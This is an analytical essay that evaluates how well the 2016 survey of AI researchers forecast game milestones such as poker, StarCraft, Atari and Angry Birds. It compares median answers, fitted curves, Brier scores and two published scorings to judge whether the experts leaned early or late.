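The figure of 7% for Libratus assumes that the chance rose in a straight line from zero on the day of the survey. The answers show only that it was below 10%. A gamma curve close to the median poker answers gives 2% for Libratus and 54% for Pluribus. A similar curve for StarCraft (with k = 3 and θ = 1.88) gives 17% and 27% for the two AlphaStar dates, so the straight-line estimates are accurate enough.

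The shape of the curve matters more for the fixed-years answers, because a constant-rate curve climbs fastest at the start and none of these respondents gave a probability for any date earlier than ten years. A straight line from zero to 70% at ten years would put Pluribus at 22% instead of 31%, and AlphaStar's first announcement at 19% instead of 27%. So it means little that AlphaStar looks less surprising under fixed years in some of these calculations.

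Going by the public dates, only Libratus arrived before the 10% point. A program that could win the World Series of Poker eight months after the survey would have surprised respondents, but many would have said that Libratus's two-player match in Pittsburgh was a different feat. Pluribus fit the question better and arrived near the middle of the fixed-probabilities forecast. AlphaStar was early but well within the range that respondents thought possible.

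### How the same poker result gets two verdicts

In April 2020, the AI Impacts post *Atari early* noted that the median respondent had given the poker milestone a 50% chance of being reached by 2019, and that a system had beaten elite professionals that year. By this account, the forecast was almost perfect. Zhang and colleagues used the same survey and program, but wrote that the respondents' 50% date was about two years after the actual achievement.

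The AI Impacts post used the median answer in one framing, while Zhang and colleagues used their curve with median parameters. Neither made a mistake. The survey team's average curve falls between the two, and by that curve, the forecast was about half a year too late.

Rounding can add to the error. Lubin wrote in *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything* that bots would probably be able to win the World Series "after four years", while the survey team's figure was 3.6 years. Four years from the survey is the end of May 2020, almost 11 months after Pluribus. A reader who counted from the paper's publication in May 2017 would have arrived at 2021.

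Zhang and colleagues also published the dates at which both kinds of combined curve reach 25%, 50% and 75%. Interpolating between these dates puts Pluribus at about 44% on the average curve and 24% on the curve with median parameters. AlphaStar's first announcement is at 27% on the average curve and below 25% on the median-parameter curve. Both events therefore came before the 50% date on either curve.

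If the strict StarCraft condition remains unmet, the forecasts look much less wrong on the combined curves than in the median answers. The median answers put the 90% date before October 2026, but the average curve gives only a 60% chance by that month, and the curve with median parameters gives 72%. The curve with median parameters reaches 75% in early 2027, and the average curve not until 2033. The average curve is lower because it includes people who thought StarCraft would take decades. In the fixed-years group, at least a quarter of respondents gave it no more than a 20% chance by 2026.

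### What the one-year allowance does

In the survey, experts forecast when superhuman play would become feasible, which happens before a public win. Comparing their forecasts with the dates of public wins therefore understates how late the late forecasts were.

Whether the Pluribus forecast came out too early or too late depends on the allowance for earlier feasibility. Pluribus's public date is six weeks after the earliest version of the 50% date, so that forecast looks very slightly too early. If six-player poker was feasible by July 2018, the same forecast was almost 11 months too late. The same allowance moves AlphaStar from 19% to about 8%, below the 10% point.

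That last figure is somewhat doubtful, because January 2018 is probably too early a date for feasibility. A date of mid-2018 would put AlphaStar at just over 10%. The allowance is the most the date should move.

For a milestone that nobody has met, the allowance helps optimistic forecasters instead. Suppose that several leading labs had tried hard to meet the strict StarCraft condition and failed by October 2026. This would show that the task was not feasible in October 2025, but a lab that started in 2026 might still succeed within a year. The fixed-probabilities line is at 85% in October 2025, which is within the range from 10% to 90%.

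The ten-year deadline in the fixed-years question passed on 31 May 2026. According to AI Impacts' figures, the respondents gave StarCraft a 70% chance of being feasible by then. A demonstration before 31 May 2027 could still show that they were right, because a lab that needed less than a year could have started before the deadline. If none comes, that will count against the forecast only to the extent that labs were trying.

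### What a Brier score adds

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. As Levermore (2023) notes, always answering 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random between 0% and 100% scores 0.33 on average.

The median poker answers gave AI a 10% chance of meeting the milestone by May 2017, 50% by May 2019 and 90% by November 2021. If AI met it in July 2019, it missed the first two dates but made the third. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are then 0.1², 0.5² and (0.9 − 1)², and the score is their average, (0.01 + 0.25 + 0.01)/3 = 0.09. If Libratus met the milestone in January 2017, AI made all three dates and every outcome is 1. The 10% forecast is then far off and adds 0.9², or 0.81, to the sum before averaging.

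| What happened | Gap² for 10% | Gap² for 50% | Gap² for 90% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker met in July 2019 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Poker met in January 2017 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| StarCraft met in January or October 2019 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| StarCraft not feasible by May 2026 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

A score of 0.09 is the best available to someone who answers in this framing. The 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The other two score 0.01 each if the event falls between the 10% and 90% dates, and one of them scores 0.81 if it doesn't. The average of the three is therefore either 0.09 or 0.36. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get the better score four times in five and average 0.14.

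The score also doesn't show whether a forecast was too early or too late, or by how much. Experts who expected poker much too late and StarCraft much too early would get 0.36 for both. Superhuman poker arrived in January 2017, four months before the 10% date, but the score would have been the same if it had arrived the day after the survey.

With the one-year allowance, a disagreement over a few months of a lab's work can quadruple the score. If AlphaStar's January 2019 announcement means that StarCraft was feasible by January 2018, that is before the 10% date of May 2018, and the score rises from 0.09 to 0.36. The October 2019 results, moved back to October 2018, still score 0.09.

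Zhang and colleagues describe a related problem, the "close-call counterfactual". If a forecaster gives an event a high chance of happening by 7 July and it happens on 14 July, the forecaster gets a bad score for being a week out. Pluribus missed the 50% date by 41 days, but this didn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast gets a penalty of 0.25 either way. If the median answer for that date had been 70%, the penalty would have been 0.49, rather than the 0.09 it would have been if Pluribus had met the date. Zhang and colleagues prefer to turn the answers into a curve that gives a probability for every date.

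Levermore scored the forecasts at a single date, 5.5 years after the survey, instead of scoring three dates. He treated the poker forecast as 90% and the milestone as met, which gives a score of 0.01 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for StarCraft. The poker score is that low only because the median 90% date happened to be exactly 5.5 years, and his method uses the last probability reached. If the median had been six years, he would have counted the forecast as 50%, for a score of 0.25. With interpolation, a six-year median would have given about 83% and a score of 0.03.

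The fixed-years answers score better still, but that is because nobody asked these respondents about the years in which the milestone was in doubt. Their answers for poker were 70% by 2026, 90% by 2036 and 99% by 2066. Any success before 2026 makes all three outcomes 1 and gives a score of 0.03, whether the success came from Libratus or Pluribus. Yet these answers imply a 50% date of March 2022, the furthest from both programs.

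Only one fixed-years answer has passed its deadline. If StarCraft was not feasible by May 2026, that answer has a squared error of 0.49 with a median of 70%, or 0.30 with a median of 55%. That is a large error for one forecast, but a forecaster who says 70% should be wrong three times in ten.

### How large were the errors?

With just two games, errors in years are easier to interpret than Brier scores. The table compares the public dates with the four kinds of 50% date. "Late" means that AI reached the milestone before the forecast date. StarCraft has two figures in the last column because the ten-year question has two published medians.

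| Game and reading | Median answer, fixed probabilities | Average of all curves | Curve with median parameters | Constant-rate curve, fixed years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker, loose: two players (Libratus) | 2.3 years late | 2.9 years late | 4.3 years late | 5.1 years late |
| Poker, loose: six players (Pluribus) | 0.1 years early | 0.5 years late | 1.9 years late | 2.6 years late |
| Poker, strict: Main Event | Same as for Pluribus if feasible in July 2019, otherwise unknown | Same | Same | Same |
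| StarCraft, loose: January 2019 | 2.3 years late | 3.3 years late | 4.2 years late | 3.1 or 6.0 years late |
| StarCraft, loose: October 2019 | 1.6 years late | 2.6 years late | 3.5 years late | 2.3 or 5.3 years late |
| StarCraft, strict: if not feasible by October 2026 | At least 5.4 years early | At least 4.4 years early | At least 3.5 years early | At least 4.6 or 1.7 years early |

The full one-year allowance adds a year to every "late" entry and changes the one small "early" entry, for Pluribus, to 0.9 years late. The allowance doesn't apply to the strict rows, which already refer to feasibility.

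The last row could have the opposite sign. If a lab could have met the strict StarCraft condition by the end of 2019, the forecast was between 1.4 and 5.1 years too late. *Atari early* called StarCraft close in 2020 but not resolved exactly as stated. Zhang and colleagues wrongly wrote that AlphaStar had used video input, but they also left StarCraft off their list of achieved milestones because AlphaStar had not beaten the very best players. Nobody is known to have run the experiment that would settle the sign of this row, which has the largest possible error in the table.

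On the loose reading, the StarCraft forecast was at least 1.6 years too late by every method. Sampling luck is an unlikely explanation. At least nine of the 12 people in the fixed-probabilities group thought it would take four years or more to reach an even chance, but AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level after 3.4 years. If half of all the authors surveyed would have answered less than 3.4 years, nine or more of a group of 12 would answer more than that only about 7% of the time.

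For two-player poker, the forecast was also too late by every method, and the same test makes luck an even less likely explanation. At least 15 of 20 people gave two years or more, which would happen about 2% of the time if half of all the authors expected success sooner. But this row uses the least natural reading of the question. It is a fair criticism of anyone who thought in 2016 that professionals would stay ahead at heads-up no-limit for several more years, but the survey didn't ask about that.

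For six-player poker, the size of the error is reasonably clear, but its direction is not. The forecast was at most six weeks too early and at most 2.6 years too late on the public date. By the survey team's own method, it was half a year too late, which is good by normal standards. Sampling error alone could change whether the forecast was early or late, since the median forecast of all the authors might have been anywhere from about two to five years.

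By every method, the experts were at most six weeks too optimistic about anything a program has publicly done. They were much too optimistic only under a strict reading, and so far only if we also assume that nobody could have done a task that nobody has demonstrated.

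## Do experts misjudge game milestones in one direction?

Outside poker and StarCraft, the 2016 survey's list of milestones gives little support to the idea that AI researchers underestimate how fast programs improve at games. On a loose reading, the forecasts for those two games were mostly too late, but two teams have scored the list and neither found a clear lean in either direction. Among the other games, AI beat every Atari game years before the respondents expected, at least on one team's reading, while the video game Angry Birds has taken longer than they expected.

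### Levermore's scoring

Levermore scored all 32 milestones as of February 2023, using the median answers from the fixed-probabilities framing. He estimated that the experts expected about nine to be feasible within 5.5 years of the survey, which left labs a year to carry them out before the scoring date. He judged that AI had met ten, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15.

The figure of nine is a sum of probabilities that Levermore estimated by eye. Poker, for example, added 0.9, while four milestones whose 10% dates were still in the future added 0.05 each. Drawing straight lines between the medians in his table gives a total of 9.2.

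For his Brier score, he used a cruder method, rounding each milestone's chance down to the last probability it had reached. AI met six of the 24 milestones this put at 10% or less, three of the seven at 50%, and poker, which was at 90%. The score was 0.21 (lower is better).

To test whether the experts' forecasts were consistently too early or too late, Levermore shifted all their dates. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 raised the score to 0.27 (his summary gives 0.26), and dividing by 1.5 raised it to 0.29. Using a factor of 1.2 instead gave 0.25 and 0.24. He concluded that the experts had been fairly accurate and would have done worse if they had all been either more optimistic or less optimistic.

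This is reasonable, but the evidence that later dates would have been less accurate is weak. Levermore suspected that his rounding penalised the experts. Straight-line estimates, which avoid the rounding, give scores of 0.22 for the actual forecasts, 0.23 for dates 1.5 times later and 0.25 for dates 1.5 times sooner, where lower is better. The order stays the same, but it depends on Levermore's decision to count one image-recognition task, sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes, as met. If he had counted it as unmet, the later dates would have scored slightly better than the actual forecasts.

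The experts' score of 0.21 is also weak evidence that they knew which tasks would come first, because giving all 32 milestones the same 29% chance would have scored 0.22. To test this another way, Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random and got a much worse score of 0.31. But he did only one shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The experts did have some idea of the order, since AI met half of the eight milestones they thought at least 50% likely and a quarter of the rest. But they lost most of the resulting improvement in their score by giving low probabilities to several tasks that AI then accomplished.

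Levermore thought AI had progressed faster than the experts expected at writing text and code, and slower at games and robotics. The table checks this by adding up the straight-line estimates for each kind of task. The grouping is new, and a few tasks could go in more than one row.

| Kind of task | Milestones | Expected within 5.5 years | Met, according to Levermore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, answering questions, explaining and code | 8 | 2.2 | 6 |
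| Playing games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Robotics | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Translation, speech, images, music, mathematics and physics | 14 | 2.8 | 3 |

The first row is the strongest evidence. If the forecasts were accurate and the outcomes independent, AI would meet six or more of those eight milestones less than 1% of the time. The outcomes are not independent, because the same language models can do several of these tasks, but the gap is still large. The robotics row provides almost no evidence, because all three tasks would go unmet more than a third of the time even if the forecasts were accurate.

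In the games row, the experts look too optimistic, whereas loose readings of poker and StarCraft make them look too pessimistic. AI met one of the seven milestones, against 3.3 expected. If the forecasts were right and the outcomes independent, AI would meet one or none about 4% of the time. But this result depends heavily on two verdicts. Counting the Atari milestone as met would raise the total to two, and also accepting AlphaStar's wins as enough for StarCraft would raise it to three, which would remove the apparent optimism.

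### A second scoring, with different winners

Zhang and colleagues scored the same survey as of 1 January 2022. From the forecasts, they calculated an expected total of 3.92 milestones by that date, and they counted two, poker and Atari. To find out how surprising this was, they simulated 10,000 outcomes, using the combined curve for each milestone to set its chance of success by that date. In 95% of the simulations, the total was between one and seven.

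A total of two is a little low but unremarkable. The total was one or none in about 4.5% of the simulations, and if the totals roughly follow a bell curve, it would have been two or fewer in about 16%. The real chance of a total that low is probably higher, because an advance that makes one milestone possible often helps with others. Unusually high and low totals should therefore be more common than in a simulation that treats each milestone separately.

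The two teams' expected totals from the same survey, nine and four, differ partly because Zhang and colleagues' tables of the 2016 answers contain only 20 of the 32 milestones. On the straight-line estimates, the missing 12 account for 3.0 of the 9.2 milestones that the experts expected. The other 20 account for 6.2, still well above Zhang and colleagues' 3.92. Most of the remaining difference is probably because Levermore used only the fixed-probabilities medians, whereas Zhang and colleagues' curves also include the fixed-years answers, which tend to be later.

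The missing milestones also account for more than half of the gap between Levermore's count of ten milestones met and Zhang and colleagues' count of two. Levermore counted five of them as met: three kinds of question answering, sorting long lists of numbers, and producing a video of a scene from a new angle. Of the 20 milestones that both teams had, Levermore counted five as met and Zhang and colleagues counted two, with only poker on both lists.

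Some of this is a matter of dates. Levermore's cut-off was 13 months later, and ChatGPT came out in between. The teams also seem to have needed different amounts of proof. Zhang and colleagues thought that language models might already be able to write a good school essay or answer factual questions better than an expert, but they knew of nobody who had tested a recent model against the survey's wording, so they didn't count these. (Levermore counted the factual questions but not the essay.)

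Both totals are consistent with forecasts that aren't biased in either direction, but the successes counted in each are almost entirely different, so the two results agree less than they appear to.

### Atari, Angry Birds and Go

Seven of the 32 milestones involve AI playing games. For each one, the table gives the median forecasts, as Levermore lists them, for the number of years until it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being met, along with the two teams' verdicts.

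| Milestone | Years to 10%, 50%, 90% | 50% date | Levermore, February 2023 | Zhang and colleagues, January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | May 2019 | Met | Met |
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | May 2020 | Not met | Not met |
| Beat the best at StarCraft II | 2, 5, 10 | May 2021 | Not met | Not met |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2, 5, 10 | May 2021 | Not met | Not in their tables |
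| Beat the best at Go with human-scale training | 3.5, 8.5, 19.5 | November 2024 | Not met | Not in their tables |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 5, 10, 15 | May 2026 | Not met | Met in March 2020 |
| Match a novice at any new computer game within 10 minutes | 5, 10, 15 | May 2026 | Not met | Not in their tables |

Atari is the best example of a milestone that experts expected later than it happened. The milestone was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, using no knowledge specific to any game. The question mentioned Frostbite, a game that requires planning and had given earlier programs trouble. In March 2020, DeepMind published Agent57, which beat the human benchmark for Atari. Zhang and colleagues accept this as meeting the milestone.

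Levermore marked the same milestone as unmet almost three years later. The reason may be the word "all", since the benchmark is a standard set of 57 games and Atari's console had several hundred. As in the disagreement over poker, someone who holds the question to its wording may reject a benchmark that would satisfy someone who wants to know whether AI can master Atari games.

If Agent57 does count, the size of the error depends on how the answers are combined. The median answers in both the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years groups put a 50% chance at ten years, or May 2026, about six years after Agent57. Zhang and colleagues' combined curve reaches 50% only in late 2033, which more than doubles the error. This is probably because the fixed-years answers rise slowly after the first decade, to a median of 60% at 20 years and 90% at 50. Curves fitted to such answers have very long tails,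 and a curve with median parameters need not match either group's view.

Forecasts for Angry Birds erred in the opposite direction. The player fires birds from a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, and an annual competition for programs includes a match against people. Respondents thought this was one of the easiest tasks on the list. Their median 50% date was May 2020. Their median 90% date was six years out, in mid-2022, according to Levermore, and seven years out, in mid-2023, according to Zhang and colleagues. Levermore still counted the milestone as unmet in February 2023. The fixed-years group had given it a 90% chance by May 2026.

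The researchers surveyed in 2019 made much the same mistake. In both surveys, the combined forecast put Angry Birds earlier than any other milestone the surveys shared. Its 50% date moved from mid-2020 in the first survey to late 2022 in the second.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that no large lab had put effort into the game, since university groups with much less computing power had won the competition in most years. The other comes from the organisers, who suspected that the task wasn't yet feasible because deep learning is poorly suited to it when programs see only video of the game. If lack of effort explains the result, the forecast may have been right about feasibility, and it would be unfair to score it on public results. If the organisers were right, the forecast was too early.

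The second explanation also matters for StarCraft. AlphaStar never had to work from video, and the explanation is a reason to be careful about assuming that a lab could easily have added that ability. But the comparison is loose, because Angry Birds mainly tests predicting how blocks will fall, and StarCraft has nothing quite like that.

The Go milestone was to beat the best players after training on no more games than they have played. The survey's note on the question gives estimates of about a hundred million games for AlphaGo, played against itself, and perhaps 50,000 for Lee Sedol over his life. A program would have to learn from about 1/2,000 as many games as AlphaGo did. Levermore marked the milestone as unmet in February 2023, but that is weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy because the 50% date was still almost two years away.

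The Go milestone in the table, like the ones for Atari after 20 minutes and any new computer game, limits how much a program may practise. AlphaStar and Pluribus became strong by playing against themselves an enormous amount, so their success is almost no evidence about these tasks. A record that includes only famous victories over champions leaves out learning from limited practice, where progress has been slower.

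### How later surveys treated poker and StarCraft

Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey left out poker because AI had already reached that milestone. StarCraft wasn't among the 18 milestones the survey kept either, so there is no forecast for it from the months around AlphaStar's Grandmaster result, when one would have been most interesting.

The survey did include Atari, and the combined forecast now gave a 50% chance by 2024 instead of late 2033, although respondents were now forecasting a public achievement rather than just feasibility. The new date was still about four years too late, as Agent57 appeared only five or six months after the survey. Among respondents who were asked for the chance within one year, the median answer was 10%.

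The original organisers instead repeated all 32 of their 2016 tasks in 2022 and again in October 2023, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which each task received around 250 estimates, compared with 24 for StarCraft in 2016. The poker question was the same, and the StarCraft question still required a program to play from a video of the screen.

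The combined forecast gave most tasks on the list a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years. Grace and colleagues name the tasks expected to take longer, such as wiring a new house and proving publishable theorems, and neither poker nor StarCraft is among them. The 50% date for both games was therefore between October 2023 and October 2033. For poker, even the start of that range was more than four years after Pluribus.

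The answers had hardly changed since 2022. Some respondents were asked for the year by which each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached. Leaving out extreme answers, their average was about a year earlier than in the previous survey for poker and about half a year later for StarCraft. Neither change was statistically significant. For poker, the 95% interval for the change ran from 3.5 years earlier to 1.4 years later.

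A future date does not prove that AI researchers were unaware of Pluribus, because the survey method could hardly have produced any other kind of date. Respondents gave a number of years from the day of the survey, so even someone who thought a task had been feasible since 2019 could answer only "zero years". The combined curve then averages these answers with everyone else's.

In a hypothetical survey, 40% of respondents answer zero years, and the other 60% all give a constant-rate curve that reaches 50% in eight years. The average curve starts at 40%. It reaches 50% when the second group's curve reaches one sixth, which takes 8 × log₂(6/5), or 2.1 years. The published forecast would be about two years, even though 40% of respondents believed that AI could already do the task.

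The respondents who did name a future date may have read the milestones strictly. That would be enough to explain their StarCraft answers, because a researcher who knew everything about AlphaStar could still say that no AI had beaten the best players from video. The explanation is less convincing for poker, because although someone could argue that Pluribus never played a tournament with changing stacks and amateurs, few people without a special interest in poker would think of that.

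Others probably didn't know the results, since the survey assigned tasks at random. The 2019 answers show that some researchers were wrong about what AI had already done. At least one person gave zero years until a 90% chance that a program would publicly beat the best Angry Birds players, and at least one gave the same answer for folding laundry as well as a shop assistant. More than two years later, Zhang and colleagues still counted neither as achieved. Other respondents probably made the opposite mistake and missed successes that had already happened.

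Some answers were also careless. In 2023, 196 people, or 7%, gave a lower probability that an event would have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Some people typed a calendar year where the question asked for a number of years. Grace and colleagues removed or corrected these answers, but they could not detect hurried answers whose numbers were in a sensible order. The wording may also have encouraged people to give a future date, because asking how many years until a task is feasible implies that it isn't feasible yet.

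The published results are not enough to separate these causes. The StarCraft dates are defensible. The poker dates probably reflect much ignorance of what had already been achieved, but they should not count as failed forecasts, because asking when something will happen is a poor test of whether people know it already has. Letting respondents answer "already feasible" would have resolved most of this uncertainty.

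### Possible causes of the errors

The 2016 respondents answered a few weeks after AlphaGo's victory, which could have made them too optimistic about games. Some evidence suggests that news can affect forecasts this way. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the 50% date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The forecast for writing a bestseller came forward by about six years. Forecasts for StarCraft and Angry Birds barely moved, so the news seems to have mainly affected forecasts for the tasks it was about.

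The 2016 answers fit this pattern. The seven game milestones had a typical 50% date five years away, compared with ten years for the other 25. However, games may simply have looked easier, and without a similar survey from before March 2016, we can't tell how much AlphaGo contributed. Excessive optimism makes forecasts too early, so it could help explain the Angry Birds forecast, but not why the forecasts for Atari and the loose version of StarCraft were too late.

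The choices of a few labs fit the record better. Rich labs worked on poker, StarCraft and Atari, and in all three AI beat strong human players earlier than most versions of the forecast. University groups worked on Angry Birds, where AI fell behind the forecast. Winning at Go with little practice would not have made a program stronger, so a lab that wanted the best Go player had no reason to limit its training.

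One weakness of this explanation is that labs don't choose games at random. DeepMind presumably picked games it thought its methods could win, so the games with the most investment may also have been the closest to being solved. Even so, researchers who knew nothing about DeepMind's plans could not have predicted which milestones would get a serious attempt. Asking about feasibility should have avoided this problem, but scoring the answers by public results, as both teams did, reintroduces it.

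Much of the disagreement about direction comes from loose wording. Poker, StarCraft and Atari each have a generous reading on which AI succeeded by March 2020 and a strict one on which it may not have. The same forecasts can therefore look too pessimistic on the generous readings or too optimistic on the strict ones. Angry Birds is the only one of the four competitive milestones where both teams reached the same verdict and the direction doesn't depend on how the question is read. Experts forecast that milestone too early, unless AI could already have reached it and nobody tried.

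Another possible cause is that most respondents knew little about the games. This should make their answers more scattered, and they were. For Atari, when respondents were given fixed probabilities, the middle half of their answers for an even chance ranged from 5 to 14 years. But ignorance alone doesn't push a median in one direction. Michael Bowling's forecast, the only dated one from a poker specialist, was more accurate than the survey, which hints that knowledge of the field helps.

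The same machine learning researchers also made large errors in forecasting two tasks they understand far better than poker: writing simple Python programs and transcribing speech in a noisy room. The median respondent gave each task an even chance of being met within ten years, and Levermore counted both as met after less than seven. Expertise in a field evidently does not guarantee accurate forecasts. Grace and colleagues make the same point about their respondents, who are experts in AI but, as far as anyone knows, have no unusual skill at forecasting. They add that the answers differ so much that most can't be close to the truth, although an average of many poor guesses can still be fairly good.

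General pessimism about AI does not seem to be the cause either. If some researchers expected everything to take a long time, those who gave late dates for the milestones should also have given late dates for human-level AI. Zhang and colleagues found no such correlation in their 2019 data. With only three milestones per person, they could have missed a weak correlation, but a strong one should have shown up.

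### How much two games can prove

Even on the loose reading, poker and StarCraft are weak evidence of a general bias. Compare two hypotheses. Under the first, experts have no bias, and AI reaches half of all game milestones before the 50% date. Under the second, experts are too pessimistic, and AI reaches 80% of them before that date. (The 80% is an assumption, chosen to represent a fairly strong bias.)

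A single milestone that AI reaches early is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, times as likely under the second hypothesis. If the two games were independent, two early results would be 1.6², or about 2.6, times as likely. If one result guaranteed the other, the figure would stay at 1.6. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should therefore make only a modest change after two early results, from 50% to between 62% and 72% confident that experts are too pessimistic.

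The true figure is somewhere between the two extremes, because the winning programs used similar training methods and both forecasts came from the same survey. Adding Atari helps less than it might, because DeepMind made both AlphaStar and Agent57, so a few good years at one well-funded lab could explain two of the three early results.

One late result has a larger effect than one early result. Under the second hypothesis, AI misses the 50% date only 20% of the time, so a miss is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, times as likely as it is under the first. Multiplying 2.56 by 0.4 gives 1.02, so the Angry Birds miss alone cancels the evidence from poker and StarCraft, even if those two results are independent and both count as early.
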